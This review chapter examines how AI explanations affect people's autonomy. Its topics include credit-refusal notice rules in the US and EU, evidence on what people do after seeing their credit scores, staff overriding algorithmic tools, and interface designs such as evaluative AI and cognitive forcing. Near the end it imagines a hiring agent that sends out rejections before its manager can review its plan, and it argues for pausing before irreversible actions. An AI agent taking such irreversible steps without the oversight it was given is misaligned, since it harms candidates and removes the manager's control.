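Questionnaires are least useful for detecting the narrowing of options that critics of counterfactual explanations fear most, because people can't report the absence of an option they have never heard of. An applicant who doesn't know about the smaller loan may feel fully in control. The career counsellors had a timetable in front of them that showed a faster plan, but they still preferred the kind of explanation that led them away from it.

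People can feel less autonomous without being less free. Both groups of business students had the same authority and the same options. Perhaps those who read the reasons felt less ownership because the reasons really would have influenced them, in which case their lower ratings were accurate. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues found that their chatbot's tailored arguments persuaded people more and also left them feeling more influenced. People who notice an influence can at least resist it, so a design that removed the feeling without reducing the influence would leave the manager worse off despite better ratings.

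Following advice does not always make people less autonomous. In self-determination theory, which underlies several of these questionnaires, people are autonomous when they endorse what they do, even if the idea came from someone else. A manager who reads a good argument for hiring a candidate, agrees with it and makes the hire can sincerely call the decision his own. But he would say the same if the argument had been chosen to persuade him and had left out the candidate's main weakness. His endorsement is better evidence of autonomy if he would keep it after learning what the argument omitted, but none of these experiments tested whether participants would do so.

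## Interviews, credit notices and explanations in real use

Researchers can explain a decision to half of their participants and not to the other half, but banks and public agencies rarely do this. Evidence from real use therefore seldom shows what people would have done without the explanation, although it does show how they behave when they have something to lose. Deadlines, supervisors and competing offers could also account for what people do after receiving an explanation.

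### What US lenders must tell people they refuse

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses her, it must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". It accepts reasons as brief as "length of residence".

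The commentary is stricter about accuracy. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not omit a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of an applicant's car counted heavily against her, the notice must include it. So a US lender can't omit the main reason when the applicant can't change it, as many recourse programs do.

Regulation B also lets a lender combine a refusal with a counteroffer, an offer of credit on other terms, such as a smaller loan, and includes a sample form for this. A counteroffer helps the applicant more than a counterfactual explanation because she can accept it at once instead of changing her circumstances and applying again. But the rules don't require the lender to look for terms it would accept or to keep an offer open for any particular time.

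If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to see the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is how often lenders have checked her record. These factors explain the score, while the other list explains the refusal, so the lender can't substitute one for the other. She could easily get eight reasons and still not know how much more income or less debt she would need.

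Vague reasons are a particular problem when a model uses unusual data. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB warned lenders that use AI not to tick the closest item on the sample form. If an algorithm refused an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. "Purchasing history" would probably also be too vague if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of the kind of shop she uses.

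A commentary in the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023), objected that the sample form itself contains broad reasons such as "unable to verify income", and that the CFPB demanded more detail about unusual data than about ordinary credit records. There is a good reason for the difference, though, because an applicant who is told she has overdue debts can check her payment records, while one who is told "insufficient projected income" is unlikely to guess that the lender marked her down for being a hairdresser.

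The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with an earlier one on complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because the act and the regulation require it. But they no longer have official examples of what is too vague when a model uses unusual data, which probably makes a vague notice harder to challenge.

Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley lists three changes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, none of which concerns refusal notices. One removes the effects test, under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not mean to discriminate. Suppose the applicant learns that length of residence counted against her and suspects that this factor mostly hurts one ethnic group. Her notice is the same as it would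 have been a year earlier, but she can no longer use it to challenge the factor under Regulation B because of its effect alone.

PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (November 2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. The article adds that a borrower refused credit after a review of her rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained it. The CFPB's commentary suggests this is partly because the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a disclosure when the information came from someone other than the applicant and from outside the lender's own files. A rental record she provided herself may therefore not trigger the disclosure.

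### What people do when they see their score

All these rules concern what a lender sends, and there is much less evidence about what refused applicants do with it. The CFPB's *Consumer voices on credit reports and scores* describes focus groups in which some people were confused and frustrated about how to improve their scores. The best field evidence on behaviour comes from people who saw a credit score, many of whom had not recently been refused credit.

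Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, ran a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. Messages telling some borrowers that they could view their FICO score reduced late payments and raised scores. In a survey of some of the borrowers, those who received the messages were less likely to overestimate their score, so the messages may have worked by correcting overestimates.

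Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, the messages must have caused the difference. Such causal evidence is rare in studies of real use, and it supports the hope that information helps people act. Late fees are common and costly, so paying on time is usually good for the borrower as well as the lender. But the experiment did not compare a score with an explanation of a decision, and its main outcomes were those lenders care about. It doesn't show what borrowers gave up to pay on time.

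Seeing a credit score may also affect people differently depending on whether the news is good. Jessica Fong and Megan Hunter studied users of a consumer finance website. According to INFORMS's *Does Checking Your Credit Score Help or Hurt?* (2022), users whose scores were falling were less likely to want to look again, and seeing the bad news may have lowered their scores further. Boston College reports that users with flat or rising scores gained nine more points after checking. The refused applicant is more likely to resemble the users with falling scores. If she reacts as they did, an explanation that encourages most people could lead her to stop looking for information she needs.

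### Giving things up for a score

People may turn down a sensible option because they think it will hurt their credit score. Inman's *Surveys reveal why some buyers don't shop for a mortgage* (2022) reports a survey by the lender Zillow Home Loans. Of the prospective buyers who didn't plan to compare lenders, 30% worried that getting several quotes would damage their score, and 15% thought all lenders offered the same rates. Inman notes that both beliefs are false.

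Trying another lender may be a refused applicant's best option, and an accurate explanation could discourage her from doing it. The number of inquiries is one of the key factors that US lenders may have to disclose. If she reads that too many inquiries lowered her score, she may decide not to risk another one. The survey didn't cover where people got their beliefs, so nobody knows how often this happens. To find out, a lender could add a sentence to some of its notices explaining how comparing lenders affects a score, and then check how many applicants in each group get a loan elsewhere.

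The Centre for Responsible Credit, a British organisation that campaigns on lending, began by interviewing 30 people on low to middle incomes who were using some form of credit. Half had been in financial difficulty during the past year, yet none reported defaulting on a credit agreement. In *Crossed wires*, the Centre suggests that credit scores may have a "disciplinary effect" that leads people to put credit repayments ahead of household bills.

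A later survey covered more than 3,400 adults in the same income range. In *Credit score marketing needs urgent reform*, published in January 2026, the Centre reports that 32% of borrowers had cut back on day-to-day expenses to preserve their credit scores. The share was 55% among borrowers who were using credit to pay off other debts. Among people who checked their scores more than once a week, it was 52% after adjusting for age, income and housing.

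This doesn't prove that looking at a score makes people cut back. People who are already worried about money may both check their scores more often and spend less, and adjusting for income wouldn't remove that difference. The survey also had no comparison group of similar people who never saw their scores. The Centre sometimes describes the result as cutting back on "essentials", but the survey phrase it quotes is "day-to-day expenses", which could include takeaway coffee as well as heating.

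Three quarters of borrowers said they would not ask their lender for help, which the Centre attributes to uncertainty about whether asking would harm their scores. This finding is closer to the worry about narrowed choices, because these borrowers know they could ask but don't feel free to. Clearer information about exactly how a request would affect their scores might help them decide whether it was worth making.

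Many of the companies that show people their credit scores also earn money as credit brokers, and 55% of respondents had received suggestions or offers of credit from their score provider. About half of these respondents felt that the offers encouraged them to borrow more than they could afford. In the interviews, many participants believed that the best way to improve a score was to take out more credit and use it regularly. It is hard to tell how much of this belief came from explanations of the score rather than the advertising around them.

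The British survey and the American experiment are compatible, because people who learn their scores may pay on time more often and some may do so by going without other things. To find out whether they are better off, researchers would need to run an experiment like the one by Homonoff and colleagues and measure spending, unpaid household bills and requests for help as well as late payments.

### Overriding a system at work

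Employers and agencies can make it easy or hard for staff to disagree with an AI system, whatever explanation they provide. In 2014, Polish job centres began using a computer questionnaire that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) describes the system. Staff could change a profile, but they changed fewer than one in 100. Accounts of the system mention that staff lacked time, feared trouble with supervisors and believed the computer was objective. Some staff must have agreed with the profiles, so the low figure doesn't measure how many felt unable to object.

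People sometimes override a system even when they need permission to do so. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline see a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a report. For the highest scores, they must investigate unless a supervisor approves otherwise. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how staff responded when a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed approval to depart from it.

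The fault gave the researchers a comparison that most workplace studies lack. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model should have calculated, regardless of whether the child turned out to be safe or in danger. The staff could not see the correct score, so they must have relied on other information, such as what the caller had told them.

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with and observations of staff who used the same tool. How far staff relied on the score depended on what they knew about a family beyond the model's data, and on pressures and incentives within the agency. They had little information about how the model calculated its scores, so the pressure to follow the tool didn't come from persuasive reasons.

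An explanation might have made it easier to disagree with the score. A worker who could see that a high score came mostly from a parent's old records could use this to justify an override to her supervisor. But the supervisor could also expect her to answer each of the listed factors before approving the override, which would add to her work. The effect depends on which decisions each person has to justify, and to whom.

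Doctors with more authority may ignore a system that gives no reasons. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina studied three radiology departments in a large US hospital. The AI tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgments and came without reasons, which made the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in one department worked out how the AI results related to their own readings and consistently used the results in their final decisions, while those in the other two departments did not use them.

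These radiologists were free to disagree with the AI, but most of them gained little from its advice. An explanation might have helped them use it. The three departments did different tasks (breast cancer, lung cancer and children's bone age), so the study can't separate the effect of the radiologists' habits from the effect of the task.

None of these workplace studies compared staff who received explanations with similar staff who did not. An agency that introduces a new system in stages could make this comparison. Some offices would get scores with explanations and others only scores, and half the offices in each group would require written reasons for an override. If overrides fell only in offices that required written reasons, the requirement would be the cause, and managers could remove it without changing the explanation. Without such a test, critics may blame an explanation for pressure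 that comes from the rules around it.

### What users ask for

Interviews can reveal uses for an explanation that an experiment with two or three possible answers would miss, but they can't measure how the explanation changes behaviour. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers. The doctors imagined using an AI system to choose a drug dose for a patient who was also seeing other doctors, and the teachers imagined using one to place students in courses. Each participant looked at a mock screen and described what they would do with the information on it.

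Mansi and colleagues compiled a list of 12 kinds of information and 60 kinds of action from the answers. They counted 2,190 mental actions, such as recognising a possible choice or deciding how far to trust the system, compared with 270 actions in the outside world, such as phoning a pharmacist, and 200 interactions with the AI system. The counts are based on how the researchers classified what people said, so they don't measure how often doctors and teachers would do these things at work.

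Participants often described using information to find options. One doctor would use the model's variables to think of other treatments, in case the patient had already tried the pain drug gabapentin and had side effects. The doctor also wanted the AI to present several possibilities. A teacher thought understanding the system could help someone "persevere and set a different goal". This is the opposite of the worry that explanations narrow people's choices, though nobody in the study was treating a real patient or had to act on their answers.

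Participants most often mentioned information from outside the model. They wanted to check the AI's output against research papers, practice guidelines and state teaching standards. They also wanted to know what colleagues had decided and why. One doctor would take more notice if a pain specialist had rejected the AI's recommendation than if a trainee had. Feature attributions contain none of this information. Helping doctors find sources that disagree with the AI might do more for their freedom to decide than explaining the model in more detail.

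Participants also cared about what would happen after they reported a problem. An explanation that reveals a mistake is of limited use if the institution takes too long to fix it. One teacher would lose faith in the system if a correction took a semester, because the student would spend that time in the wrong class. One doctor wanted an answer to a medical question within about 20 minutes. Just under half of the borrowers in the British interviews had found errors in their credit reports, and those who contacted their providers waited at least a month for a correction, sometimes while they needed credit.

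People who shop or choose films online may want less information. For *Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2023) held focus groups about recommendations for products, housing and films with 30 people aged 19 to 35, most of them students. Under the heading "Freedom to decide", they report that participants wanted to control how much explanation they received. One said, "I should be able to decide how much information is provided to me." Participants feared being overloaded, but also wanted to be able to ask for more, compare alternatives and correct the system.

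The freedom in that heading is mainly the freedom to choose an explanation rather than a film or a flat. The two can conflict, because someone who asks for the short version may never see the sentence that mentions a better option, and she can't know in advance whether the longer version contains one. The stakes were also low, and the researchers asked people what they would like instead of watching what they did. Someone who skips the details about a film might read every line about a mortgage refusal. Designers could respect both kinds of freedom by letting people choose how much detail they see about the model, but always showing them that other options exist.

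### European rights to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, they can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

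The EU Court of Justice clarified the GDPR phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found she could not be relied on to pay. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against hers.

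The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed, and it has the same weakness, because the judgment doesn't settle how many changes the company should describe or how it should choose them. But the Court also tied the explanation to her right to contest the decision, which gives her an argument if the company describes only the changes least likely to start a dispute.

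These GDPR rules are less useful to the job candidates the manager rejects. If he really makes the decision himself, it is not solely automated. The Court extended the rules somewhat in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), where it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Whether the candidates have the same protection therefore depends on how heavily the manager relies on the AI's recommendation, which they can't easily find out.

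Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would fill much of this gap. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, even if a person makes the final choice. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. If a rejected candidate asked on these grounds, the employer would have to explain what part the AI played as well as what the manager decided.

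Article 86 of the AI Act and most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone the main high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules but depends on them to define which systems are high-risk. In late 2026, someone who wants an explanation therefore has a stronger legal basis in the GDPR.

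The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, is more immediately relevant to borrowers. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a borrower's creditworthiness, the borrower can ask for human intervention, which includes a comprehensible explanation, a chance to give their point of view and a review of the decision. The lender must also refer refused applicants to debt advice where relevant. An adviser who doesn't work for the lender can raise options that the lender's model doesn't include, such as borrowing less, trying another lender or doing without the loan.

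Colorado is taking a narrower approach. As Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. This would help someone like Aisha, whose bank had the wrong figures, more than someone whose data are accurate.

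Most of these rights entitle people to information and a way to challenge the decision. A refused applicant can then do something besides meet the lender's criteria, which matters if the decision was wrong. The rights don't require the lender to approve her if she follows its advice, or to describe more than one way to get approval. The AI Act protects the manager's options more directly. Article 14, which is also among the rules the EU has moved to postpone, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output. An employer would have to let the manager reject a recommendation, although the manager might still hesitate to do so if he had to defend every rejection to his boss.

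## Designs meant to leave the choice with the person, and how they tested

An employer can let the manager reject a recommendation but give him a screen that makes him unlikely to do so. Researchers have therefore tried changing what people see and when they see it. Their designs aim to reduce the loss of freedom that occurs when people overlook options, lean towards the one the system favours, or feel that the decision was never theirs. They can't reopen an option that a lender or employer has closed. Designs that offer several counterfactuals mainly serve people affected by a decision, such as the loan applicant, while most of the others serve people who make decisions, such as the manager.

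### Several counterfactuals, and tools for exploring them

An applicant who reads about three routes to approval instead of one is less likely to overlook the route that suits her. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, cite a loan experiment by Bove and colleagues in which people who explored several counterfactuals understood the system better and were more satisfied than people who saw only one. However, the career counsellors studied by Upadhyay and colleagues still missed faster plans even with two counterfactuals.

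Another design lets the applicant direct the search herself. Kölmel and colleagues tested this with 64 students in Karlsruhe, who spent half an hour working out how a model used five inputs labelled A to E. Each click produced ten counterfactuals. The search settings stayed fixed for one group, and the program changed them at random for another. The third group could use sliders to make each input more or less likely to change, or to exclude it.

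| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | Own control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

The students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but found the work more frustrating. The differences in tested understanding and satisfaction were small enough to be due to chance.

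Sliders did poorly in this test as a way to teach people about a model. The result is weaker evidence about how they would work for the applicant, who would have a reason to exclude income if she knew she couldn't earn more. The students had no such reason to exclude "C" and no decision to make afterwards.

In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people a mock-up of a video feed with sliders for how much their searches, their age or their friends' activity should influence what they saw. The participants said they wanted an active say in their recommendations. Interviews about a mock-up can't show whether they would keep using the sliders or watch anything different.

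As Barocas and colleagues warned, enough counterfactuals would reveal the model, and with a simple model it takes very few. Take the invented loan formula again, with an applicant who earns £50,000, has two years in her job and owes £10,000. Suppose she learns that any of these changes would just be enough:

- £10,000 more income
- two and a half more years in the job
- no debt and six more months in the job

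The first two show that a year in the job counts as much as £4,000 of income. Six months therefore count as £2,000, so clearing the debt must supply the remaining £8,000, and each pound of debt cancels 80p of income. She now has the whole rule:

income + £4,000 × years in job − 0.8 × debt ≥ £60,000

The applicant has to know, or guess, that the model is a weighted sum, and a complicated model would take far more answers to work out. But the rule the lender wants to protect is also the information that would help her most, because she could use it to check any plan she thought of.

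### Evidence for each option

A manager who reads a recommendation and the reasons for it sees the case for one candidate. Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes an alternative called evaluative AI. The system may filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend any. The manager picks a candidate, asks for the evidence for and against her, and then does the same for anyone else he wants to consider. The design is mainly meant to keep the system from steering his choice, and it might also keep him from overlooking people.

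Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that gives each fact a weight:

weight = log(chance of the fact if the option is right ÷ chance of the fact if it is wrong)

Suppose 60% of successful sales managers had led a team before, compared with 20% of unsuccessful ones. Having led a team then has a weight of log(0.6 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.1, which supports hiring. A negative weight would count against hiring, and a fact equally common in both groups has a weight of zero.

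Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model got half of them wrong. Only the first group in the table saw the model's answers, so for the other two groups the figures show how often people reached the same answer as the model.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
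| The model's answer and the evidence on it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The evidence on that answer, with the answer hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| The evidence on all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% |

People who saw the evidence on all three prices copied far fewer of the model's mistakes than people who saw its answer. They took no longer, and their confidence better matched their accuracy. Hiding the answer without showing the alternatives worked less well, apparently because people couldn't tell what the evidence was meant to support.

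The benefit depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with showing the answer, showing all the evidence reduced agreement with the model by 20.6 percentage points when it was wrong and by 6.6 points when it was right. If people behaved the same way with a model that is right 80% of the time, then in 100 decisions they would avoid about four of its mistakes and reject about five more of its correct answers. They would still get some of those four decisions wrong by picking the other wrong price. On these figures, the design could improve accuracy only if the model was right less than about 76% of the time.

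Evidence can also mislead by itself. In a follow-up study, all the evidence on one house favoured a medium price. Everyone who saw the evidence on all three prices chose medium, but the actual price was high.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less encouraging result from 375 people in Germany, who estimated how likely it was that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. One group could press buttons to see the evidence for and against. Their estimates were the least accurate of the five groups, though the differences could be due to chance, and they took about 52 seconds per stranger, compared with 41 for people who had no AI or only its recommendation. Despite a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy, only 63% opened both sides of the evidence every time. The question had only two possible answers, which may have weakened the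 test, because the balance of the evidence then largely reveals the AI's recommendation.

Kornowicz also asked people to describe how they had decided. Those without AI mentioned 3.1 of the strangers' characteristics on average, those who saw only a recommendation mentioned 2.0, and those with the evidence buttons mentioned 1.6. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI support narrows what people consider, and the design meant to prevent narrowing did no better than the others. However, people who had used an AI could describe their decision by mentioning the AI, so they may have considered more characteristics than they listed.

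A design can also change how people decide without changing how often they are right. Suppose half of all candidates are suitable. One manager accepts 80% of the suitable candidates and 10% of the unsuitable ones, while another accepts 90% and 20%. Both are right 85% of the time, but the second accepts people on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory separates the two qualities with these formulas, where H is the share of suitable candidates accepted, F is the share of unsuitable ones accepted, and Z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve:

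d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Both managers have a d′ of 2.12, so they are equally good at telling candidates apart. Their thresholds, c, are 0.22 and −0.22.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures with 290 people, who judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. The AI was right 70% of the time. Compared with people who had no AI, those who saw its recommendation had thresholds 0.19 lower, and those who also saw an explanation had thresholds 0.34 lower. People who saw evidence but no recommendation had thresholds 0.09 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no higher.

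The result supports the worry about steering, because measuring accuracy alone would have missed the shift. But a lower threshold isn't always worse. People without AI were very cautious, and a manager who demands too much evidence turns away good candidates. The advantage of leaving out the recommendation is also less certain than it looks, because the estimates are imprecise and the gap between drops of 0.19 and 0.09 is small by comparison.

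### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing keeps the AI's recommendation but has the person think before seeing it. A manager who writes down his own choice first can compare it with the AI's answer, and he may feel more strongly that the final decision is his.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation at once, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so an employer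 who introduced one could widen the gap between these two groups of staff.

Newer experiments show that forcing can make people resist good advice as well as bad. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, the AI gave its answer only if the person had already answered differently. People then followed it less often than when they saw its answer from the start. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice, but less confident when they accepted correct advice. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

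Showing advice only when it disagrees with the person fits Spillner and colleagues' view that people look more carefully at explanations that surprise them. They also suggest reversing the roles, so that the person explains the decision and uses the AI to examine how each factor might have influenced it.

What people are asked to think about also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI first set out a plan. Before judging the draft, some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental load, and combining the two had no clear advantage. But people found the "what if" questions more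 helpful, so, as with the career counsellors, a designer who went by people's preferences would have picked a version that reduced overreliance less.

The evidence on forcing is mixed. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found forcing made people depend more on automation. Answering first may not build skill either. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on nutrition decisions in which people learned from explanations without recommendations, but not from recommendations shown after they had given their own answers.

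### Opposing arguments, as in a court

A single recommendation can make a doctor feel that her job is to approve it. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025), in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, propose giving her two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive argument, and letting her judge between them. Either one system presents both diagnoses, or two systems each argue for their own. The main aim is to keep the decision with the doctor, though the design also addresses steering by the AI.

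In a trial by Fregosi and colleagues, medical students and clinicians diagnose ten cases. The AI system gives a single recommendation for each of the first five and opposing arguments for each of the other five. After each set, participants rate 22 statements about how far the system influenced them, whether the decisions were theirs and how responsible they feel, such as "I regard the decisions I reached through the system as entirely my own." Most of the experiments on evidence and forcing measured reliance or accuracy, but not whether people felt the decisions were their own. Data collection was still under way when the researchers described the study, so the design is untested.

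Everyone sees the opposing arguments second, so practice or tiredness alone could produce a difference, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge. Half the participants should see those arguments first. Seeing two well-argued diagnoses may also make it harder for a doctor to think of a third, even if the third is correct. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, showing the case for a second answer did not significantly improve accuracy.

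### Explanations on request

Unwanted advice that contradicts someone's first idea can provoke reactance. Letting people ask for advice or explanations avoids this and gives them control over how much time they spend on the AI.

Kokje and colleagues tested this in two experiments with the same face-matching task. When people could ask for the AI's answer, they followed it more often than when it always appeared, probably because people ask when they are unsure. But when they could ask for a score of how similar the faces were, they followed the AI less often, and overreliance fell. Accuracy did not differ significantly in either experiment.

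*JudgmentLens* (2026) takes a similar approach with a tool for understanding complex court judgments. Readers can skip an explanation, return to the original text or look for other evidence. In the evaluation, readers reported how much control they felt they had. The evaluation did not systematically include known AI mistakes, so it doesn't show whether readers would have used that control to catch one.

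The question becomes harder with AI agents, which carry out many steps on a person's behalf. In Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, the proposal is that users decide when they see explanations and which kinds. The explanations would cover three things:

- what the agent did or plans to do, step by step
- what it is unsure about or has assumed
- how several agents divided the work and settled disagreements

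Suppose the manager tells an agent to fill the post. It writes the advert, screens the applications and sends out rejections. If he asks for an explanation at the end, he might discover that the agent has already rejected a candidate he would have liked. Jang and Sundar want the agent to explain its plan before it starts, when he could still change it. They also want users to be able to give instructions midway, not just pause the agent or take over.

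The paper reports no trial of the proposal and warns that too much explanation can overwhelm people and weaken their oversight. Letting the manager choose when to get explanations also has a limit, shared by all explanations on request, because he can't ask about a step he doesn't know was important. An agent should therefore stop before actions he can't undo, such as sending rejections, whatever settings he chose.

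### Which designs have changed choices

The table separates effects on what people chose from effects on how they felt or what they understood.

| Design | Loss of freedom it addresses | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several counterfactuals | Overlooked options | Changed choices in a role-play, but people still missed faster plans | May reveal the model |
| Control over the search for counterfactuals | Overlooked options | Understanding and ratings only, with no clear gain | More effort and frustration |
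| Evidence for each option | Steering, overlooked options | Changed choices in one experiment; no clear effect on evidence thresholds in another, where recommendations lowered them; no gain in a third | Often slower; people may reject more good advice |
| Own answer first, or questions before advice | Steering, weaker ownership | Changed choices in several experiments | People dislike it and may reject good advice |
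| Opposing arguments | Steering, weaker ownership | No results yet | Two persuasive arguments to read, at least one of them wrong |
| Advice on request | Steering, reactance | Changed choices, in different directions | People may not ask when they should |
| User-chosen explanations for AI agents | Overlooked options, weaker ownership | Untested proposal | Too much information, or the wrong settings |

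Most of the choices that changed in these tests were about whether to follow an AI on a question with a known answer. Less overreliance on AI when estimating house prices is a good sign for hiring, but it doesn't show that a manager would notice more candidates or choose by his own standards. Researchers could test that by giving managers a shortlist that leaves out someone who fits their stated priorities, and counting how many managers find her with each design.

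### People who want plain advice

All these designs require more work from people. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people given evidence but no recommendation took about 20 seconds longer per decision than people given only a recommendation. At that rate, a manager with 200 applications would need more than an extra hour.

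The objection is strongest when time is short. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 medical providers simulated cases of badly injured children and asked whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The providers made more correct decisions with a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. Their results with the summary alone were not significantly better than with no AI, but they did not differ significantly from their results with the summary and recommendation either, so the small trial can't show that the recommendation made the difference. The providers liked the version with recommendations best overall, although some thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

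The timing of the recommendation may have helped. It came at the end of each case, when many providers had already formed a view, so it often worked like advice after a first answer. It did not slow them down. Similar timing might suit the manager, who could read the applications and form a view before seeing the AI's pick.

Someone who asks for plain advice is also choosing how to spend her time, and a design that forces her to study five routes to approval overrides that choice. A loan applicant might reasonably want one recommended route, with a line saying that others exist and a button to see them. Some people would not always press it. In Kornowicz's experiment, more than a third of those with evidence buttons left some of the evidence unopened, even with money at stake. So if the lender knows that a smaller loan would be approved today, it should say so in the first sentence.
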